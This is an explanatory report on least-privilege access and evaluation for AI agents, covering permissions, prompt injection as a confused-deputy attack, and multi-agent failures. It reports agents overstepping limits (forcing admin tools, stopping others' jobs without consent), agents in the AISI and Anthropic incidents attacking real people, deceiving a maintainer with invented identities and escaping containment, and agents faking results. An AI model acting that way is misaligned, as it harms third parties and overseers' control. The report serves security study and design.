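# Least-privilege access and evaluation for AI agents, and the gaps in NIST, EU and ISO frameworks

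## AI agents, tools and permissions

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out successive actions through software tools in order to reach a goal. A chatbot returns text and leaves the rest to a person. An agent can search a company's files, edit them, run programs, send email and set other agents to work on parts of the job. The official American definition, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is close to this: typically one or more generative models, plus software that equips them with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". (The three agencies, which deal with technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires the term.)

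The access that makes an agent useful also determines how much damage it can do by mistake. Under the long-standing security rule of *least privilege*, a program gets only the permissions its job requires. The rule assumes that somebody knows those requirements before the job starts, which is often only partly true for an agent.

Organisations that run agents will mostly deal with three governance frameworks. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. The EU AI Act is a law that binds companies that place AI systems on the European market or use them there. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and an outside auditor can certify that they conform to it.

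### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. Software around the model assembles a prompt containing the user's goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a *tool call*, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command or fetch a file. The model doesn't run anything itself. The surrounding software executes the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. A programming agent's main output is often the code it has changed rather than the final message.

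In this loop, the agent plans how to reach its goal, makes a tool call, revises the plan based on the result, and then makes another call. Codex gives its model a tool for writing down and updating the plan. In other agents, the plan may be only a few sentences of generated text, or just the next tool call.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request by a model that causes a system outside it to read, write, compute or transmit something. The definition covers harmless actions, such as looking up a public web page, as well as actions like paying an invoice. The paper cites a study that found 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

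Plenty of software uses a language model without being an agent in this sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide published in December 2024, separates agents from *workflows*. In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in code, and the model supplies the content of each step. In an agent, the model directs the process and picks the tools as it goes. Anthropic recommends the simplest arrangement that works, and reserves agents for open-ended problems where the steps can't be written in advance. That advice is about cost and reliability, but it also matters for security, because it is much easier to write permissions for a fixed sequence of steps.

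Whoever gives an AI agent access usually has to do so before the agent's plan is complete. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the developer of an Android app chooses from a set list of permissions and presents them to the user at installation. Anyone who doubts that the app needs them can analyse its code. An agent has no such code to analyse, because it in effect writes a new program for each request it receives in ordinary language. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make a similar comparison with conventional distributed systems, where the code fixes which component calls which. An agent works out its sequence of calls while running, from text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has read so far.

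The contrast is only partial. A web browser runs scripts that its makers have never seen, and does so fairly safely, because it can tell which site each script came from and confine the script accordingly. Christodorescu and colleagues make this comparison and find both safeguards inadequate in agents, because the source of an instruction in the prompt is hard to establish and confinement is either missing or only probabilistic.

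### A report for one recipient

Zhou and Zhang illustrate the problem with a small office task. A user asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records, have a second agent review the draft, and send the reviewed report to one named recipient.

A programmer could write this as a workflow in four steps. If the assistant is an agent, it decides which records to open, how to process them, what to tell the reviewing agent and when the draft is ready. It might total the figures on the user's machine, or upload them to a hosted analysis service, which would give another company the records. The finished report could be identical either way, so a user who looks only at the report wouldn't know which had happened.

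Much of the vocabulary for this subject dates from 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, explained how a computer with many users can keep them out of one another's files. A *principal* is anyone or anything that can hold authority and be held accountable for its use. Here the user, the assistant, the reviewing agent and the hosted service are all principals. *Authentication* establishes which principal is making a request, as when the mail server checks that a message comes from the assistant. *Authority* is everything a principal may access and every effect it may produce. A *permission* is one part of that authority, such as reading a particular record. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, permission to read differs from permission to write.

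Zhou and Zhang add two terms for how the assistant gets its authority. A *grant* gives the assistant part of the user's authority for this task, on stated conditions (these records, this recipient) and within the employer's policy. An *approval* is explicit permission from the user or a designated reviewer to take a sensitive step or widen the grant. The second agent's judgment that the draft reads well is therefore not an approval to send it unless someone has given that agent the power to approve.

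People easily confuse these terms. A valid password or token establishes the assistant's identity, but not whether this particular email is part of its task. If the assistant's tool list includes an email tool, the assistant can call it, but may not have permission to send the email. A trusted staff directory can supply the recipient's address, but it can't authorize a second recipient.

Each step of the task needs its own permission, and having one does not bring the next along with it:

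| Step | Permission the step needs | What that permission leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Reading those records | Showing them to anyone else |
| Process them on a hosted service | Disclosing those inputs to that service | Using a different service |
| Hand the draft to the reviewing agent | Sharing the draft with that agent | Letting the reviewer pass it on |
| Send the report | Sending the approved content to the named recipient | Other recipients, or a draft changed after approval |

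The most important point is that permission to read the records does not include permission to send them. The assistant has to read them to do its work, and once their text is in the prompt, the model can copy it into an email as easily as into the report. Nothing in the text itself marks the difference. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem with people, using the example of a taxpayer who releases income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They called this "putting strings on information" and reported that systems able to do it were rare and incomplete.

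Ordinary permissions are still poor at limiting an agent to a particular action. Surapani and colleagues give the example of *email.send*, a standard permission that allows its holder to send mail without specifying the recipient or the task. The user has authorized the assistant to send one email to one person, but the permission the mail system issues may let it send any email to anyone. The additional access is *excess authority*, which means permissions the assistant holds but does not need for its task, whether or not it uses them.

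### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles, largely because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Every attempt to break into the systems of the day had succeeded. Two of the principles matter most for agents.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines least privilege as the principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors rather than to prevent them. For example, an AI assistant that can open only approved records cannot expose payroll data outside that set if it misreads a user's request. Least privilege also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit after a misuse. NIST, NSA and CISA restate the principle for agents almost unchanged in their voluntary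 practices of October 2026, which advise organisations to limit an agent's access to the information, systems and tools it needs for its intended tasks.

Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that the checks must cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They also argued that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. In the report example, suppose the user approves the email on Monday, the assistant queues it, and the recipient moves to another company on Tuesday. A system that relies on Monday's approval will still send the report.

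The natural place to apply least privilege to an agent is the tool call, where generated text becomes an action. In a *policy check*, software outside the model decides whether the call may run. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes", and the system around it still has to decide whether the action is authorised. Codex is a partial example. According to Bolin, as of January 2026 its prompt described the agent's file and network permissions. Such a description informs the model but cannot stop a call. A sandbox (a confined environment) enforced limits on the command-line tool that came with Codex, but tools that users connected from elsewhere, such as those on MCP servers, ran outside the sandbox and had to enforce their own limits.

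Even a check on every call can miss things. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks does little to separate a click that opens a record from one that emails it. Christodorescu and colleagues regard finding the right level for the check as an open research problem. This would probably not have surprised Saltzer and Schroeder, who described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules and saw a violation as a reason to look hard at that part of the design.

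### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program that holds authority from two sources can pass every access check and still do harm if it mixes them up. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the compiler's directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission, not the user's. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to indicate which one it was using for each file. His remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and authorises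 its holder to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which they did not have.

*Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, one of the approved records might contain a request to send a copy of the report to an outside address. The user's request and the record reach the model in the same prompt, and the model may produce the matching tool call. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a version of the confused deputy, in which whoever wrote the line uses the user's authority to send mail. The agent's case is harder than the compiler's because the misleading request is inside a document, and the model may act on it one time and ignore it the next. Designers also can't simply forbid agents to act on what they read, since an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation.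 Christodorescu and colleagues therefore distinguish an attack from an ordinary adjustment by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. If a record contains a note that its figures continue in another approved record, the assistant should consult that record. A note that names a second recipient would widen the task, which the record's author has no authority to do.

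## How agents come to exceed their task

An agent can exceed its task even when no attacker has misled it. The usual name for this is *scope creep*, the growth of an agent's permissions or actions beyond its assigned task. The term covers three different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Three kinds of scope creep

*Accumulated permissions* are access rights that an agent keeps after finishing the tasks that required them. The assistant in the earlier example prepares a report from approved records and sends it to one recipient. Over the following months, its employer might ask for other reports, and an administrator might add access to the payroll system for one and to a customer database for another. If nobody removes that access afterwards, the assistant will end the year with far more authority than any one report needs, even if the model has not changed.

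The assistant can also widen its own task during a single run. Suppose the approved analysis service returns an error, and the assistant finds another service and uploads the records there. The model generated the upload as a plausible next step towards finishing the report, without anyone suggesting it.

Prompt injection can cause the same upload if one of the records contains a line telling readers to send the data to that service. An investigator could not tell the two uploads apart from the list of tool calls alone. Clearer instructions from the employer might have prevented the improvised upload, but they would do less to prevent the injected one, because the record's author is trying to get around them.

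| Remedy | Accumulated permissions | Task widened by the agent | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates and regular reviews of access | Removes them | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Limits stated in the prompt, or training to respect them | No effect | Makes it rarer | Unreliable, because the injected text competes with the limits |
| Tracking where each instruction came from | No effect | No effect | Addresses the cause |
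| Policy check on each tool call | Leaves them in place but can block their use | Blocks calls that the policy excludes | Blocks calls that the policy excludes |
| Live monitoring | No effect until the agent uses them | Can stop a run under way | Can stop a run under way |

Agents accumulate permissions mostly because of human habit. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, explains that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has just become useful. He says organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

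The survey that Zorz describes fits this account. Of the 1,100 IT and security decision-makers surveyed, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer.

The same survey is much less useful for measuring how often agents exceed their tasks. Three in four organisations reported an AI-related security issue or "warning sign" in the past year, a very loose category. About a quarter reported each of three narrower events: an agent connected to a system without security approval, reached data it shouldn't have seen, or started an action nobody had approved. Any of the three kinds of scope creep could explain any of those answers. Only 49% of respondents said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so many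 could not have known how often these events happened.

### Excess authority and overreach

An agent has excess authority when its permissions exceed what its task requires. An auditor can find this by comparing the permissions with the task before the agent has done anything. An agent *overreaches* when it takes an action that its task did not require, without approval from anyone entitled to give it. For example, an agent that has payroll access it doesn't need, but never uses it, has excess authority but has not overreached.

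The opposite case, overreach without excess permission, is harder to judge. Suppose a user asks a programming agent to fix a bug in one function. The agent fixes it, then rewrites a slow function elsewhere in the same file. The rewrite works and the user is pleased, but it is overreach under the definition above. Access control would not prevent the rewrite, because the agent needed permission to edit that file to fix the bug.

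An agent that rewrites a slow function without being asked has overreached even if the rewrite works, because overreach depends on who made the decision. The user now has to review a change they didn't ask for. People use agents partly for their initiative, and an agent that asked before every small improvement would be tiresome, but this one could have left the function alone and mentioned it in its final message, with almost no inconvenience to anyone.

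The boundary depends on how one describes the task. If the bug fix cannot work unless the other function changes too, that change is part of the job. If the user had asked the agent to clean up the whole file, the rewrite would have been part of the job. The boundary also depends on how finely the system divides permissions. If each function had its own permission, the agent would have needed an excess one to do the rewrite. Permissions are usually coarser than this, which explains why some overreach requires no excess authority.

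### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this quieter sort of overreach by testing whether agents pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. The study used 544 simulated office and technical tasks, each with six tools. Three were standard tools, and three had broader access, made larger changes or bypassed safeguards. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that any one of the six could complete the task alone.

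In the simulation, the first call to each standard tool returned a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeded. The powerful tools always worked on the first call. In one task, an agent had to enrol a student in a course. The normal enrolment tool returned an error with an instruction to retry, but the agent instead called an administrative tool that forced the entry through and bypassed the usual constraints.

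Yang and colleagues call an agent's choice of tool over-privileged only if another tool with a lower privilege level could also complete the task and the agent has not yet ruled that tool out. They counted a standard tool as still available until the agent had tried it. Their main measure is the share of tasks in which an agent made an over-privileged choice within five turns.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

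Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two small models, and both became far less likely to carry out harmful tasks. The rate of over-privileged choices fell slightly in one, from 68.8% to 62.5%, but rose in the other, from 50.4% to 60.7%. These results make sense because a task such as enrolling a student is not harmful, so there is nothing to refuse. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, lowering the rate for Qwen3-8B to about 27%.

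A follow-up found that the main measure misses a good deal. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 tasks in October 2026 on eight models. They pointed out that an agent could try all three standard tools once, receive three temporary errors and then use a powerful tool, and the original measure would not count it. A second try at any standard tool would have worked. When they counted every use of a powerful tool, some models looked far worse:

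| Model | Powerful tool before trying every standard one | Powerful tool at any point | Finished with standard tools only | The same, with privilege labels and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

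Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This restraint meant that it completed only about a fifth of the tasks by any route, though an employer might well prefer a reported failure to a forced database entry.

The last column comes from two simple remedies. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool description rating its privilege from 1 to 10, and an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry before moving to a more powerful one. With labels alone, most models worked through the standard tools first but then used a powerful one anyway. Adding the instruction led more of them to finish safely, although for GPT-5.2 and Claude the instruction did at least as well without the labels. Control labels giving each tool's typical response time did not reduce over-privileged choices in any model.

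In two of the locally run models, the agents used a powerful tool in under 10% of tasks when nothing failed. Ordinary errors therefore account for most of the problem, at least in those two models, and errors are common in real systems. But these results come from a simulation with interchangeable tools and five turns, and the models are older than those in the incident described below. These studies also measure overreach by agents that already had more authority than they needed, so an administrator could have prevented every use of a powerful tool by not supplying those tools.

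### The AISI incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a far more serious case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for testing hacking skills. Agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models over a total of 122 runs, in virtual machines isolated from its other systems. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

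On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

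In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. Agents also tried to deceive other people directly, and some left material online that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent events.

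AISI acknowledged that its own setup contributed to this. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt gave the agent the false impression that no solution existed within the intended limits. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had not revisited that decision as models became more capable. No system monitored the runs live. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI's technical report also says that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

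The agent's internet connection made the action possible but did not authorise it, although the lack of stated limits makes it fair to question whether this was overreach. The task was to find data in a simulated network, and AISI had no authority over a stranger's software project to pass on to an agent. The agent also had more access than it needed, since downloading tools doesn't require the ability to contact anyone on the internet. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

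In August, AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under unusual conditions, could not estimate how likely they were elsewhere, and did not know to what extent the agent had treated its targets as part of a simulation. The last point matters because mistaking real people for characters in an exercise is a different fault from disregarding them.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the progress summary the agent had used during its long run, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm real people and was out of scope. It still continued in every sample, even with 16 added facts. Five other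 models also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would cause harm.

So mistaking the targets for simulations does not explain the behaviour very well. Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning" as the explanation, meaning that the model's reasoning led to the wrong conclusion that its current approach was acceptable. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for calling the maintainer simulated, and in many runs it did not consider possible harm.

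The experiment also suggests how well stated limits work. When the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples, down from all of them. That is a large improvement from a single instruction, which might work better still in the main prompt, where an operator would normally put it. Even so, the three failures are a reason not to rely on instructions alone. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

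### Access settings or the model?

Companies' explanations of several similar cases focus heavily on access settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real third-party systems during security tests. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, giving them more authority than anyone intended.

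The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating all such cases as one phenomenon. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he distinguishes three kinds. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment before a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI deliberately allowed access. A better sandbox would help in the first case and a configuration check in the second, while AISI needed to reconsider its decision. Martin sees the lack of monitoring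 as the failure they had in common.

A count of incidents does not show how they differ. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had documented 44 cases involving major developers' agents. The total includes agents that acted against their users' intentions or left test environments, but also agents that faked results. Faking results is a serious fault, but it is not scope creep.

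Researchers also disagree about how much to blame the models. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She said that talk of agents going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put more weight on the fact that agents from several developers keep taking unauthorised routes that look useful.

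AISI's results give some support to both. None of the 19 actions could have happened without the open connection. But five of the seven models took no such action in their 44 runs, so the connection can't be the only cause. Those five may have been better behaved or just less capable of the sustained effort Mythos 5 made, and 44 runs are too few to tell which.

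## How one agent's failure spreads to others

In a *cascading failure*, a fault in one agent or tool causes further faults in the systems that depend on it. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example misreads an approved record and puts the wrong total in its draft. The reviewing agent checks the wording but not the total, a purchasing agent uses the total to set next month's budget, and a fourth agent orders stock to match. A good test for a cascade is whether correcting the first mistake in time would have prevented all the later ones, as correcting the total would have here.

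If ten agents misread ten different records, they make ten independent errors, and correcting one leaves nine. If one agent deletes a customer database, the damage may be far worse than a wrong stock order, but it is a single large error until another system acts on the missing data. Distinguishing these errors from a cascade matters because a company can stop a cascade partway by checking what one agent hands to the next, while that check would neither prevent nor reverse the deletion.

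### Routes from one agent to another

Failure spreads most simply when one agent accepts another's false result as input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, attribute this partly to agents handing over work in free text, where missing information is easy to overlook. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with a required departure airport field would have made it stop and ask. The report also cites a study of a three-agent pipeline in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

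Shared memory can spread a fault without any message between agents. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that the agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies did not prevent this.

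Shared credentials make a single fault more damaging. If five agents log in through one service account, the account needs every permission that any of them needs. An attacker who takes over the least important agent through prompt injection can use the access of the most important one. The log may show only the account, which makes it hard to tell which agent acted. An administrator who disables the account to stop one agent also stops the other four.

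Automatic retries can prolong a brief fault. Retrying a failed request helps if the fault has passed, but if the system is overloaded, each retry adds to the load. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

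Delegated tasks can also keep running after the plan they belonged to has ended. Suppose the user cancels the report after the assistant has told the reviewing agent to send it when ready. Unless the software passes the cancellation on, the reviewing agent will still email the report even though the assistant has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend a stop signal that reaches every sub-agent, plus time limits in case the signal fails. Limiting the authority passed to a sub-agent would also reduce what a leftover task can do.

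Finally, agents built on the same model can make the same mistake without any contact with each other. This is a common cause rather than a cascade, but it weakens the protection that a second agent is meant to provide. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and models. But using different models offers only partial protection. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

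### An illustration of how far a fault spreads

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose each faulty agent can affect *b* others that the fault has not yet reached, and each of those accepts the fault with probability *q*. Each faulty agent then produces *bq* new ones on average, and the expected number of further agents affected over four levels is:

*bq* + (*bq*)² + (*bq*)³ + (*bq*)⁴

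With *b* = 3 and *q* = 0.5, this is 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + 5.0625, or about 12.2 agents. With *b* = 1 and the same *q*, it is about 0.9. The fault grows from level to level if *bq* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Better checking can make a large difference even when the connections stay the same. Lowering *q* to 0.3 with *b* still at 3 reduces the total to about 3.1.

The calculation assumes that each agent accepts the fault with probability *q*, regardless of what the agents before it did. Shared models break this assumption, because when one agent accepts a false total, others on the same model are more likely to accept it too. In the extreme case, all the agents accept a given fault or all of them reject it, with equal probability. Half of all faults would reach no agents and half would reach all 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120, for an average of 60 instead of 12.2. A tester who examined one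 agent at a time would find the same 50% acceptance rate whether or not the agents were independent.

Errors can also shrink as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. Over three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy dropped slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. But the questions covered general knowledge, so a later model could compare a claim with what it learned in training. It couldn't check a total taken from a company's private records that way.

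A single *q* for every agent is therefore too crude. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors either at one agent or in the input that all agents shared, and measured how each agent changed the error it received. They combined these measurements along the connections between agents to predict the errors' effects. Across six ways of organising a team, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, against 0.47 for a direct regression. So it seems possible to predict which arrangements are more vulnerable, at least for question-answering tasks with planted errors.

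### Permissions that are harmless separately

Agents can also combine their authority in ways that a review of each agent's permissions would miss. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives an example with two agents. One can't approve anything, but it writes evidence for a review and has access to a release once someone approves it. The other reads the evidence and decides whether to approve, but can't use the release. The first agent can influence the decision about its own access through the evidence it writes, even though neither agent's permissions look alarming on their own.

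Parisel's analysis looks for such combinations before the agents run, starting with a tree of the organisation's resources, arranged by division and department. The distance between two permissions is *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1), where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. For example, finance and engineering are departments of the same division, so *D* is 1. If *F* is 1.75 for their sensitive resources, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22.

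One agent counts as able to influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their permissions are far enough apart to reach a chosen threshold. An agent's *effective autonomy* is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. The analysis then raises a warning in any of these situations:

- An agent that approves access can influence the agent that uses it.
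- An agent that needs approval can influence the agent that gives it.
- The permissions of connected agents extend across areas that the organisation wants to keep separate.

In the example, each agent stays well within the limit on how broad one agent's permissions may be, but the two together still trigger the warning about influencing an approver.

Parisel proves that the distance between two resources is never greater than the larger of their distances to any third resource, and that lowering the threshold or adding agents to a group never removes a warning. These are mathematical results and do not show how agents behave. The analysis assumes that influence can travel along every path and expose all the permissions at the other end. It also relies on the organisation to map its resources and approvals correctly and to choose sensible thresholds. Parisel presents it as a cautious screening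 method and reports no test on real agents.

The method isn't cautious in every respect, because it drops connections below the threshold. In the worked example, the approver can write to a queue that the requester reads, but the analysis leaves this channel out because the permissions involved are so close together. The distance also doesn't distinguish reading a file from deleting it. The method is probably best used to list combinations for a person to review. An empty list would not show that the system is safe, and the method doesn't replace a check on what a single agent can do by combining its own permitted reads.

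### When no agent takes responsibility

A fault spreads further when each agent that could stop it leaves that job to another agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single programming agent with a team of nine. A manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight coding agents built one part each. The coding agents could not message each other. All nine agents used the same Claude model.

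One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the data provided, so the experiment measured which one was sacrificed.

The teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, but not on a second one, which was to build a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points,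 and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had detected harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. On this estimate, *diffusion of responsibility* accounts for 84% of the gap. The estimate is based on correlation, and the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. The explanation was also weaker for the recommender, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

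The coders mostly stayed within their assigned tasks, which is usually what an employer wants from an agent. They already had tools for editing the shared files, so a lack of permission doesn't explain why they left faults alone. Narrow tasks can prevent overreach but still leave nobody responsible for the whole system.

On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap with single agents, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was responsible for the whole system didn't reliably close it either, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought the sepsis teams back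 to the single-agent range, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the recommender.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and compete for a shared resource. They compared teams in which each user had an agent with a single coordinator that served everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios. These are the results for Claude models in three of their four environments, with teams whose agents could message each other:

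| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

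The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents in larger teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good result for the group can hide a bad one for a particular user. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message each other.

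In the fourth environment, personal assistants edited a shared food order or booking, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but the message was in its context in only 47–67% of those runs. Many agents placed the order before reading their messages.

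Paliskara and colleagues then tried remedies on the runs that had failed. When they simply reran them with Opus 5, the agents honoured the request 45.5% of the time, so a remedy had to beat that figure. Allowing only a lead agent to check out reached 47.4%, which is barely higher. In a separate test, rules against early checkout and overriding other agents helped somewhat, but the overrides continued. A check in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read every pending message raised the share of runs that honoured the request to 73.1%.

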